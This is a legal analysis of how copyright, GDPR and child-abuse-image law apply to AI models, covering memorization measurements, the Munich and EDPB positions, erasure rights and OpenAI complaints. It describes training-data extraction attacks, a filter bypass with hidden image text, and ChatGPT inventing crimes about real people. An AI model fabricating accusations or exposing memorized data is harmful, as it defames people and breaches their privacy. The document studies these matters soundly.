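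The prediction is plausible because the statutory definition already depends on what people can get out of an object. US courts have also dealt with works that vary between uses. In 1982 a federal appeals court held that a video game's sights and sounds were fixed in its memory chips, even though each player changed their order, because much of the display recurred every time. By analogy, a model that reliably reproduces a chapter looks like a copy of it, unlike one that produces a single sentence of the chapter in a million attempts.

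A serious objection, however, is that an encrypted file of a novel is a copy even if nobody at hand has the key, and the difficulty of opening it normally matters only to the harm. Cooper and Grimmelmann come closer to this view in *The Files are in the Computer*, where they treat memorized material in a model as a copy in copyright's sense. A court that followed them would focus more on whether the text is in the weights than on how hard it is for users to extract.

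### Measuring how easily a passage comes out

If "straightforward" is to be the test, someone has to measure it. The probability that a model produces a given passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. For a passage of 50 tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.99, then p is about 0.61, and the passage will appear in roughly three attempts out of five. At 0.90 per token, p falls to about 0.005, or one attempt in 200. A small change in the probability of each token therefore greatly changes the probability of the whole passage.

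A user can also try again. If each attempt produces the passage with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Reaching an even chance takes 69 attempts if p is 0.01 and 693 if p is 0.001. A researcher with access to the weights can find p without sampling, by running the real passage through the model once and reading off the probability of each token.

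Cooper, Lemley and colleagues applied this measure to 14 models and 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. For each stretch of 100 tokens, the researchers gave the model the first 50 and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50. They started a new stretch every ten characters until the end of the book, which gave about 27,000 overlapping stretches for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%.

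To check that the threshold was strict enough, they ran the procedure on four books published after Meta's Llama models had been trained. Apart from popular quotations and boilerplate such as copyright notices, nothing came near 0.1%. They also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which its developers had not trained on whole copyrighted books. When tested on one such book, it completed only famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Matches above the threshold are therefore good evidence of memorization, though the model may have learned the passage from a source other than the book being tested.

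The table gives the share of each book's text that falls inside at least one passage with the stated probability or higher. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the case against Meta.

| Model | Book | 1% or higher | 10% or higher | 50% or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
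| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B had also memorized essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. Passages with an extraction probability of at least 25% covered more than half of the book. But the model had memorized only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from all of Books3. Defendants like to cite such averages, but a copyright claim concerns a particular work. For most of the 200 books, less than 2% of the text was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B even at the 0.1% threshold. The researchers picked half of the books by hand, partly for their popularity, so these results don't show what share of all books a model has memorized.

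### Where the functional test works and where it doesn't

Some of these results would be easy to judge. Cooper and colleagues extracted *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B using only the book's first few words and settings that produce the same text every time. Under any meaningful reading of the functional test, the model contains a copy of that book, but it almost certainly doesn't contain a copy of *Sandman Slim*. One set of weights can therefore infringe one author's copyright and not another's, which makes it harder for authors to sue as a class.

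Llama 1 65B is a harder case. Passages that it would complete at least half the time cover 4.4% of *Harry Potter*, or more than 3,000 words scattered through the book, which a court could well consider a substantial part of the work. But the user has to supply about 37 words of the original to get the next 37, and someone who can do that for the whole book presumably owns it already. Courts would have to decide whether retrieving text this way counts as straightforward.

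The measure is also stricter than copyright law because it requires every token to match, whereas a changed comma would not persuade a judge that a passage wasn't copied. Cooper and colleagues report that a passage close to the 0.1% threshold often comes out nearly word for word on a single attempt if the program always picks the most probable next token. A passage rated "one in a thousand" can therefore be easy to copy closely enough to matter to its author.

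The Suno case shows how far courts could differ on what counts as easy. Getting a matching song took up to 176 identical prompts. The Munich judges rejected one of GEMA's claims because they thought this was too many for users to be able to call up the song whenever they chose. But they held that the outputs reached a public, because the site had 2.2 million visitors in one month. An American court applying the functional test might look only at the individual user and find 176 attempts far from straightforward.

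Relying on suppression raises a further problem, because Lemley and Cooper's test concerns the model, while most users can only reach the system. Suppose a company puts an excellent filter in front of Llama 3.1 70B. Users can no longer extract *Harry Potter*, but the company's engineers still can, and so could anyone who stole the weights. If a court measured ease of extraction through the public interface, adding the filter would mean the model no longer counted as a copy, even though its weights hadn't changed. I expect courts would resist that conclusion, since a pirated DVD is still pirated when it is locked in a cupboard. The issue doesn't arise with an open-weight model, because downloaders can leave the filter out.

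### The EU code's commitment on outputs

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers more practical guidance. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they meet duties under the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. The code's copyright chapter covers how signatories collect data from the web, respect opt-outs and receive complaints, and it includes a commitment on outputs.

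Signatories promise to use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users against them in the documentation. The commitment applies whether the developer builds the model into its own product or supplies it to another company.

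This is a non-output standard, so a signatory need not show that its weights are free of protected text, and the word "proportionate" leaves room for some failures. The code does not specify a technique or a numerical limit. Researchers have proposed a limit called near access-freeness, which restricts how much likelier an output can be than under a model that never saw the work. The commitment is more demanding than it looks for a developer that supplies bare weights, because a filter on the developer's own website does not apply when a customer runs the model elsewhere.

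Following the code is not a defence in a copyright suit either. Suno argued that compliance with the AI Act justified its conduct, but the Munich court replied that the Act and copyright law are separate. It quoted the code's statement that adherence "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright".

### What each reading requires

| Complaint | What the developer must achieve | Would a filter be enough? |
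|---|---|---|
| Training copy, US or EU | A licence, or a use that fair use or an exception covers | No, though it may support a fair-use defence |
| Output, US or EU | Non-output, including close imitations | Yes, if it works |
| Weights, under the Munich rulings | Non-memorization | No |
| Weights, under *Getty* | Nothing, if the model has never stored the work | No need for one |
| Weights, under Lemley and Cooper's test | No straightforward extraction | Doubtful for a hosted model, no for an open-weight one |
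| Output commitment in the EU code | Non-output | Probably, for a hosted model |

Adjusting the weights so that the model stops reciting a book might satisfy the functional test, as long as a slightly different prompt doesn't bring the text back. It is less clear whether this would satisfy the Munich court. A claimant would lose the outputs that prove memorization, but the judges said in the Suno case that the reproduction right does not require repeatable rendering. A claimant who found the text another way could still argue that the weights hold it.

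Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, objects that courts are creating a duty developers have no technical means to meet, because nobody can selectively remove memorized content from a model. This is a little too strong, because a developer can retrain without the book, though it would have to train a new model for each successful claimant. Okoń also thinks that treating memorization as infringement favours closed models over open ones. That seems right in practice, since anyone can measure passage probabilities in downloaded weights, while a company can deny outsiders access to its own. Cooper and colleagues point out that US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, as they have with bootleg DVDs, and that this could extend to a model.

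None of these readings requires provable deletion. If a model learned something about how mysteries unfold from the novelist's book, copyright gives her no right to have that influence removed, as long as the model does not store or reproduce her expression. She could also grant a licence covering training, storage in the weights and outputs, which would resolve her complaint without any change to the model.

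## Reading a data-protection demand

Data-protection law covers any information about an identifiable person, however it is worded, whereas copyright protects a novelist's wording. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever a company processes such information, and storing it counts as processing. If Susan asks a developer to delete her phone number, the GDPR clearly covers the training file that contains it and any reply that includes it. It covers the model's weights only if they contain personal data. If they don't, the developer may be able to meet her demand by cleaning its files and filtering the model's replies.

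### The European test for weights

In 2024 the Irish regulator put this question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so regulators have to examine each model separately.

A model counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from it is insignificant. The likelihood of a user getting such data through queries, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant. A regulator must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time, available technology and who has access to the model. It may therefore expect tougher testing of a public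 model than of one that only a company's employees can use.

The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average isn't enough. Suppose the training data mention ten million people, and a model reliably outputs the phone numbers of ten of them. The likelihood is high for those ten people, so the model is not anonymous.

Output filters help a developer meet only part of this test. The EDPB wants regulators to consider direct access to the model, and notes that measures on outputs may do nothing to prevent direct extraction. Keeping the weights on a secure server makes access by outsiders less likely, but the test also covers the means available to the developer, whose engineers can bypass the filter.

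Some models contain personal data by design. The EDPB gives the example of a generative model fine-tuned on someone's voice recordings to imitate that voice. By the same reasoning, the add-on files that adapt an image model to depict one celebrity would also contain personal data.

A developer who claims that a model is anonymous should expect the regulator to look at this evidence:

| Area | Evidence |
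|---|---|
| Sources | How the developer chose them, and what it did to avoid or limit personal data |
| Data preparation | Filtering, and replacing names with codes, or reasons for not doing so |
| Training | Methods that discourage memorization, including differential privacy, which limits the effect of any one record on the weights |
| Outputs | Measures that make personal data less likely to appear in replies |
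| Audits | Code reviews and analysis of whether the safeguards should work |
| Attacks | Attempts to extract or reconstruct training data, and membership tests, which try to tell whether a record was in the training set |
| Records | Risk assessments, the data protection officer's advice, web addresses of sources, and who tested the model and with what results |

None of these items is conclusive. If a model survives an attack, that is evidence only that it resists that kind of attack. The records may also include the ratio of training data to weights, but this is an average, so a regulator can learn little about Susan from it.

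### Hamburg's contrary view

Hamburg's data-protection authority (HmbBfDI) had reached the opposite conclusion in July 2024. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* argues that language models store no personal data. Its example is the name Mia Müller, which a typical program splits into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", which is a fact about language rather than about any particular Mia Müller. By contrast, the identifiers that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as vehicle identification numbers, pick out a particular person or thing.

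HmbBfDI knew that researchers had extracted personal details from models, but doubted that this changed the legal position. A match might be a coincidence, and checking it requires the training data. The attacks also take expertise and time, and German law may forbid some of them. One attack reportedly cost only $200, but the authority replied that this figure covered 25 million queries and left out the skilled work and the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

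The argument about tokens would also imply, wrongly, that a text file on a disk contains no personal data. The file is a series of numbers, and you can't learn anything about Mia Müller from them until a program puts them together. The EDPB similarly says that information can relate to a person even in a form only machines can read. HmbBfDI answers that encrypted text has a key that restores all of it, while no key restores a model's whole training set. That is true, but Susan is worried about only ten digits of that set.

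The argument about effort is better, though less convincing than it once was. Someone searching a model for strangers' data needs the training set to check the results, but Susan knows her own number and can test a chatbot in a minute. Hamburg is probably right that most people's details leave no recoverable trace, since a phone number on one web page is much harder for a model to memorize than *Harry Potter*. That suggests few claims about weights will succeed, but it doesn't show that weights can never contain personal data.

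Other authorities are divided. In 2023 the Danish regulator took a view close to Hamburg's, comparing a model to a statistical report. Germany's federal commissioner said in a press release (BfDI, 2025) that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) took a middle position, treating the prompt as the key that identifies the person. On its view, the answer depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that prompt in a given application.

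The dispute affects when unlawful training makes later use of a model unlawful. Hamburg holds that it never does. The EDPB agrees only if the model is anonymous. Otherwise, it says, a company that deploys someone else's model should make an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully on personal data. The two sides are closer on filters, which Hamburg also recommends to prevent extraction. Fuchs (2025), who heads the Hamburg authority, stresses that the EDPB's opinion consistently relies on safeguards in the system around the model.

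### Personal data for whom?

The Court of Justice has not decided whether a model's weights are personal data, but on 4 September 2025 it ruled on a related question in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which didn't have the list linking codes to names.

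According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. But Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* explains that whether coded data is personal data for a recipient can depend on whether that recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. The Court separately judged the agency's duty to tell commenters who would receive their data, and did so from the agency's own position when it collected the comments.

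This means the same model weights could be personal data for the developer but not for a customer. If a model has memorized an anonymous post about a rare illness, the developer might be able to trace the post to its author through the training files, while someone who downloads the model could not. The ruling gives little support for arguing that the weights aren't personal data when the model correctly completes "Susan's phone number is", because the user then has both the name and the number.

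### A reform still under negotiation

The EU may change these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would have narrowed the GDPR's definition of personal data. It also included a new Article 88c on when AI developers can rely on "legitimate interests", the legal basis that lets a company use data without consent if people's rights don't outweigh its reasons for using the data. The proposal's safeguards included an unconditional right to object, according to a summary by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states.

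The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their own position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data. Their text would still make it easier to train AI on personal data. In *AI* (2026), a statement by the Austrian privacy group noyb, Max Schrems calls it a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The group complains that the text presumes AI companies have an overriding interest, and that its safeguards mostly refer back to existing GDPR duties, including the ordinary right to object.

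None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February, after which the institutions must negotiate a common text. So a developer must still answer Susan under the existing GDPR in December 2026.

### What Susan can ask for

| Right | What the developer must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
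| Erasure (Article 17) | Delete her data | The developer no longer needs the data, used it unlawfully, or relied on consent she has withdrawn; she has objected successfully; or certain other grounds apply |
| Objection (Article 21) | Stop using her data | The developer relies on legitimate interests (or a public task), and she has reasons arising from her own situation |
| Correction (Article 16) | Correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data | The data is wrong or incomplete |

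The developer normally has one month to respond, with two more months for complex or numerous requests. Retraining a large model from scratch for each request would be unrealistic in that time.

Developers usually rely on legitimate interests to use data copied from the web, so people who want their data erased often start by objecting. Objecting works best before training, when the developer can delete Susan's sentence from a file. The EDPB suggests that developers leave a reasonable period between collecting data and using it, so that people can act in time, and offer an opt-out that requires no reasons. If Susan objects after training and the weights contain her number, removing it from future training sets does not fully resolve her objection, because the developer still stores the number in the weights.

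The GDPR does not define erasure, but regulators have accepted methods short of destroying every trace. In 2018 the Austrian authority allowed a company to comply by making the data permanently anonymous. The same approach would suit model weights. Susan's sentence may still have shifted them slightly, but if nobody can recover anything about her by reasonable means, what remains is hard to call personal data. Erasure from the weights would then require non-memorization rather than provable deletion, so adjusting them might be enough, provided the number stays unrecoverable.

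Correction is harder to apply to a model than to a database. A bank can change a wrong date of birth in one field, but a chatbot may generate a wrong date without having stored any date. If so, deleting training data won't help, and the person needs the system to answer differently or not at all.

Article 18 comes closest to requiring suppression. While a company checks whether data is accurate or considers an objection, the person can ask it to restrict processing, which generally means keeping the data but not using it. A filter on Susan's number might be enough for a few weeks, but the developer would still have to decide on her request.

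The right to erasure has exceptions. A company can keep data it needs for freedom of expression and information, a legal duty or public task, public health, or legal claims. It can also keep data for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics if deletion would make that work impossible or seriously impair it. The expense of deletion is not an exception. The freedom of expression exception would probably apply to a politician's request to remove a corruption conviction from a chatbot, but is much less likely to apply to Susan's home number. If an author sues a developer over its training files, the developer can keep them as evidence, but that does not entitle it to train another model on them.

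### What search engines were allowed to do

The best European precedent for suppression comes from web search. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed two notices about the auction of Mario Costeja González's property to recover social-security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. In *Google Spain* (2014) the Court of Justice held that Google could be required to remove such links from the results of a search for a person's name, even if the pages were true and the newspaper could lawfully keep them online. But the public's interest in the information could outweigh the person's rights, for instance if the person had a role in public life.

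This remedy, called delisting, is a form of suppression. Google can keep the page in its index and show it to someone who searches for the auction rather than for Costeja González by name. He got much of what he wanted, because people looking him up by name would no longer find the notices first.

The French regulator fined Google €100,000 for refusing to remove links from its search results worldwide. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court held that EU law required removal only from the member states' versions of the search engine, along with measures to prevent or seriously discourage users in the EU from reaching the links through other versions. A national authority could still order worldwide removal in a suitable case. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a filter that works well for users in the EU, even if some find a way round it.

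The comparison is weaker for the model's weights. The newspaper's freedom to publish gave it a lawful reason to keep the notices, and Google only helped people find them. If a model has memorized Susan's number, the developer holds the number for its own purposes and needs its own legal basis.

Delisting is also easier to carry out accurately than blocking a fact in a chatbot. Google removes particular links from the results for a particular name. A chatbot can express the same fact in many ways, and a block on one name affects everyone who shares it. The developer of an open-weight model has no results page to edit and can't treat users in Paris differently from those in New York.

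### How OpenAI has answered complaints

One of the most detailed public answers is in the *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) from Ireland's Data Protection Commission. In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data that it had used for training. Dissatisfied with the response, they complained to the Dutch regulator, which passed the case to the Commission.

OpenAI explained that its training data has no index by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but that would not find every mention of someone. It searched for the complainant's verified address and found nothing. In reply to their objection, it promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training and not to train on content from their account. The Data Protection Commission asked whether they were satisfied, got no reply and treated the complaint as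 resolved. The record does not mention any test of OpenAI's existing models. One regulator was willing to close the complaint on these terms, but that does not establish what the GDPR requires.

OpenAI had taken a similar approach in Italy, whose regulator, the Garante, restricted ChatGPT in March 2023. According to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, the company offered EU residents a form to opt out of having their data used for training. It also offered to erase inaccurate information, but said correcting it was technically impossible at the time.

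*C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records a complaint that noyb made in 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block the date in replies to prompts such as the person's name, but only by blocking everything else about them too.

Late that year, users discovered that ChatGPT did have such blocks. When it was about to write "David Mayer", it stopped mid-reply and showed an error message. OpenAI explained that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and lifted the block. Other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor ChatGPT had falsely said went to prison for bribery, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor it had falsely accused of sexual harassment. Another was Guido Scorza, a member of the Garante's board.

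The blocks stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false stories under those names, but also from discussing Turley's articles or anyone else called Jonathan Turley. One researcher showed that a blocked name hidden in faint type in an image could end a user's session. The blocks reportedly did not apply to developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, which suggests that OpenAI had added the blocks to the ChatGPT system without changing the models' weights.

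In a more serious case, a Norwegian named Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025). The crimes were invented, but the reply also included correct details about his family and home town. noyb (2025) argued in its complaint to the Norwegian regulator that the reply broke the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate.

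By then ChatGPT had begun searching the web for information about people, and it no longer repeated the story. The group noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model. But probably no training document described these murders, so removing documents would probably not have helped. The group asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to stop it producing inaccurate results. This is a demand for the model to behave differently, which suppression could meet if it worked reliably.

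Both complaints are now with the Irish regulator. The group still listed the first as pending in December 2025 and Holmen's in early 2026.

The Italian case went furthest before it failed. In *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the regulator, Garante Privacy, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a public information campaign, after an investigation that began with a ChatGPT bug in March 2023. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had lacked a valid legal basis for using personal data in training.

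A Rome court annulled the whole decision against OpenAI on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). OpenAI had set up an Irish company in February 2024, nine months before the fine. As The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* explains, this brought it under the one-stop-shop system, in which Ireland takes the lead. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the court ruled on a single point of jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The judgment therefore gives developers no guidance on training or erasure.

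Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record as one fine and "zero survivors". It points out that regulatory pressure still changed products, since OpenAI introduced its opt-out within weeks of the Italian intervention. So far, developers have learned more about what regulators will accept in negotiation than about what a court would require.

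### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can do more than have a name blocked. The EDPB says that if a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine it, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase part of the dataset. If that is not possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order must be proportionate, so a regulator can consider the harm, the amount of personal data, the cost, and whether retraining would solve the problem. A regulator seems very unlikely to order a developer to erase a general-purpose model over Susan's number alone, but it might if the developer had trained the model on millions of stolen medical records.

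In the United States, the FTC has made companies delete models. The country has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so the agency has mostly used its powers against unfair and deceptive practices. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested data from Facebook users, to destroy algorithms derived from that data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, whose photo-storage app had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The company had to delete the resulting models and algorithms and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Orders against the diet company WW in 2022, and against the camera maker Ring and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, also required the companies to delete models or algorithms built from improperly obtained data.

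These orders require the company to delete the model's weights because of how it made the model, regardless of what anyone can extract from it. A filter would not satisfy the order, and neither would a test showing that the model had memorized no faces. Because the company deletes all the weights, it doesn't have to prove that they no longer contain one customer's data.

But they are orders against particular companies and give individuals no right to have a model deleted. They also concerned specialized products, which are far cheaper to rebuild than a large language model. The FTC would probably have a harder time getting such an order for a general-purpose model if only a tiny part of the training data were tainted.

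### California's definition

California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's main privacy law to specify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output personal information. A company in California therefore can't argue, as Hamburg did, that a language model by its nature contains no personal information.

The definition refers to what an AI *system* can output, which may leave room for suppression. A developer could argue that a system with a reliable filter is no longer capable of giving out Susan's number. She could reply that the capability remains if simple rewording gets past the filter. The developer's argument would be much weaker for an open-weight model.

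California's right to deletion is also narrower than the GDPR's. It covers information that a business collected from the consumer, and generally excludes lawfully public information. Someone who typed medical details into a chatbot therefore has a stronger claim than Susan, whose number came from a website. The state also addresses the problem of blocklists by letting a business keep a confidential record of deletion requests to make sure it honours them.

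### Who has to prove what

In the copyright cases, GEMA had to show that its songs came out of the model, whereas under the GDPR the developer must be able to demonstrate its own compliance. According to the EDPB, a regulator can find a breach of this duty if the developer's documents do not allow it to confirm that a model is anonymous, even if nobody has extracted any personal data. The GDPR does not prescribe a technical form of proof. A developer could offer certified removal, which mathematically bounds how far the model differs from one trained without Susan's data, or it could rely on good records and thorough testing.

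The developer also has to justify a refusal. If Susan objects for reasons related to her situation, the developer must stop using her data unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests or needs the data for legal claims. If it dismisses a request as clearly unfounded or excessive, it has to show why.

The developer can ask Susan for more information if it has reasonable doubts about who she is. If she claims that a statement is false, she will probably need evidence. In a 2022 case about search results, the Court of Justice held that people who want links removed must show that the information is manifestly inaccurate, but need only provide evidence they can reasonably be expected to find. Holmen could presumably do that with official records. Someone who disputes a colleague's account of an argument would find it much harder.

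Susan may also have to help the developer find her data. Under Article 11, a company that can show it is unable to identify someone in its data need not give that person access to the data, correct it or erase it until they supply enough information to be identified. OpenAI could realistically give this answer because it has no index by person. Susan may then have to give the developer her phone number so that it can find the number in the training files and remove it.

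## Reading the law on child sexual abuse material and obscenity

A developer usually learns of a problem with a phone number, a novel or a face from the person concerned. The criminal law on child sexual abuse material applies even if nobody complains, and nobody can license the material or consent to it. In the United States, at least, the rules for this material are very different from those for adult pornography, though developers often cover both in one policy under a heading such as "sexual content".

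### CSAM and obscenity

US federal law defines CSAM, which the statutes still call child pornography, as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving someone under 18. Making, sharing and possessing it are crimes, almost regardless of context. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982) the Supreme Court held that states can ban its distribution whether or not it is obscene, mainly because producing it involves abusing children and circulating it harms them again. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) the Court allowed states to ban possession too, even at home.

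Most adult pornography, by contrast, is lawful in the US. The First Amendment does not protect obscene material, but prosecutors must meet a three-part test from *Miller v. California* (1973). The average person, applying contemporary community standards, must find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex. The work must depict sexual conduct specified by law in a patently offensive way. It must also, as a whole, lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Even if material is obscene, a state cannot punish someone merely for having it at home, under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969).

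No fixed classifier can apply the legal test for obscenity. A classifier scores a single picture against a cut-off that the developer chooses, but a jury has to consider the whole work, so the same picture might be obscene in one publication and lawful in a medical textbook. Juries in different places can also reach different answers, but only within limits. In 1974, for example, the Supreme Court overturned a Georgia jury's conviction of a cinema manager for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a mainstream film.

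Appeals courts disagree about whose standards apply online. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, adopted a national standard for internet obscenity in 2009, and the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, declined to follow it a year later. A company serving both states from one model can't set a cut-off that matches the law in each. But it can choose a stricter rule of its own, such as no explicit images at all, and enforce it with a classifier. Intimate fakes of real adults fall under the separate likeness laws described earlier.

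Uncertainty about what counts as obscene matters much less to developers when the images are sexual images of children, because developers have no good reason to allow anything close to the legal limit. Prosecutors are still greatly affected by it when the child in the picture does not exist.

### AI images of children who don't exist

In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to computer-generated images that appear to show a minor. The Supreme Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because it covered material that was neither obscene nor made by abusing a child. The Court left in place a separate provision on innocent pictures of real children altered to look sexual, noting that these pictures affect the children's interests.

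Congress responded in April 2003 with a new offence, 18 U.S.C. 1466A. The official text, U.S. Code's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, covers visual depictions of any kind, including drawings, cartoons and sculptures. An image can fall under it in two ways:

- It depicts a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct and is obscene.
- It shows, or appears to show, a minor in one of several listed graphic acts and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

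Prosecutors don't have to show that the minor exists. They must show a link to interstate commerce, but using the internet is enough. Producing, distributing or receiving such an image carries 5 to 20 years in prison for a first offence, and simple possession carries a lower penalty. The section has been applied even to a hand-drawn cartoon. Hall and Carpenter (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Supreme Court to review their client's conviction over the drawing, which was on his computer.

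The main decision on AI images so far came from the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, on 25 August 2026. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the opinion. Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing AI-generated images, and with sending them to a minor. They conceded that the images depicted no actual child. The court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge and left the others in place.

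The judges reasoned that *Stanley* protects possession at home and that *Osborne* made an exception to protect real victims. The government argued that synthetic images could help offenders groom children, normalize abuse, and make real victims harder to identify. The Seventh Circuit replied that the Supreme Court had rejected these arguments in 2002 and that only the Supreme Court could reconsider them. According to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026), one judge agreed with the result but wrote separately that courts would benefit from new guidance, given how far the technology has advanced.

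The ruling offers developers little reassurance. The child-protection group PACT points out in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* that it concerns possession within the home of images that depict no particular child. A company that generates an image for a customer is not a private person at home, and it may be both producing and distributing the image. It is harder to say whether the company does so "knowingly" when its software runs without anyone watching. A defence that it did not know would weaken with every report it received and ignored.

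### Four duties

These laws leave a developer with four distinct duties.

| Duty | Basis in US law | Would blocking outputs be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep CSAM out of the training data | Ban on knowing possession | No |
| Don't generate or deliver it | Bans on production and distribution | Yes, if the block works |
| Report and preserve what it finds | Federal reporting law, strengthened in 2024 | No |
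| Don't build or share a model for the purpose | General criminal law, such as aiding an offence | No |

The reporting duty is unusual because it can require a provider to keep material it would otherwise delete. A US online provider that becomes aware of apparent CSAM must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. Since 2024, the provider has also had to preserve the contents of the report for a year. A cleaning program that deleted every match without reporting it would therefore destroy evidence. Providers have no general duty to search for CSAM.

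In *Position*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn say that both AI developers and the platforms that host AI tools have these duties. The statute refers to providers of communication and storage services, so it clearly covers a company running a public chatbot, but it is less certain whether it covers a laboratory that only trains models.

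Kale and colleagues also cite more than 440,000 reports to NCMEC of AI-generated material in the first half of 2025. But Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the previous year's AI-related reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected CSAM in data it had collected for training. Many of the 440,000 reports were therefore probably about training data rather than material that models generated.

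The statutes give only a narrow defence to someone who finds illegal images by accident. Under Section 1466A, a person has a defence to possession if they had fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. A developer with a thousand in a dataset cannot use this defence and has to rely on not having known about them.

It is less clear whether the law covers the weights, and no court appears to have decided the question. Section 1466A defines a visual depiction to include electronically stored data that is "capable of conversion into a visual image". Congress presumably meant ordinary image files, but if a model had memorized an illegal photograph and could reproduce it closely, a prosecutor could argue that its weights meet the definition, much as the Munich court found that weights contained copies of songs. The prosecutor would still have to prove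 that the developer acted knowingly.

### British and European law on the tool

US law deals with models built to generate child sexual abuse material mostly through general rules on helping others commit crimes, and Kale and colleagues urge lawmakers to create specific liability for building or distributing them. The UK has done this in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", defined as a thing made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the definition covers both a file of weights and a website. The maximum sentence is five years, according to a UK government factsheet.

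This offence probably does not cover a general-purpose image model, because its developer did not make it to generate child sexual abuse material, even if some users abuse it that way. Someone who adapts the model for that purpose commits the offence, and so does anyone who then knowingly keeps or shares the adapted model. A filter would not help them, because possessing the adapted model is the crime. A site that hosts users' files is not liable if it did not know what a file was and removes it promptly on finding out. Company directors can be personally liable if they consented to the offence or deliberately ignored it.

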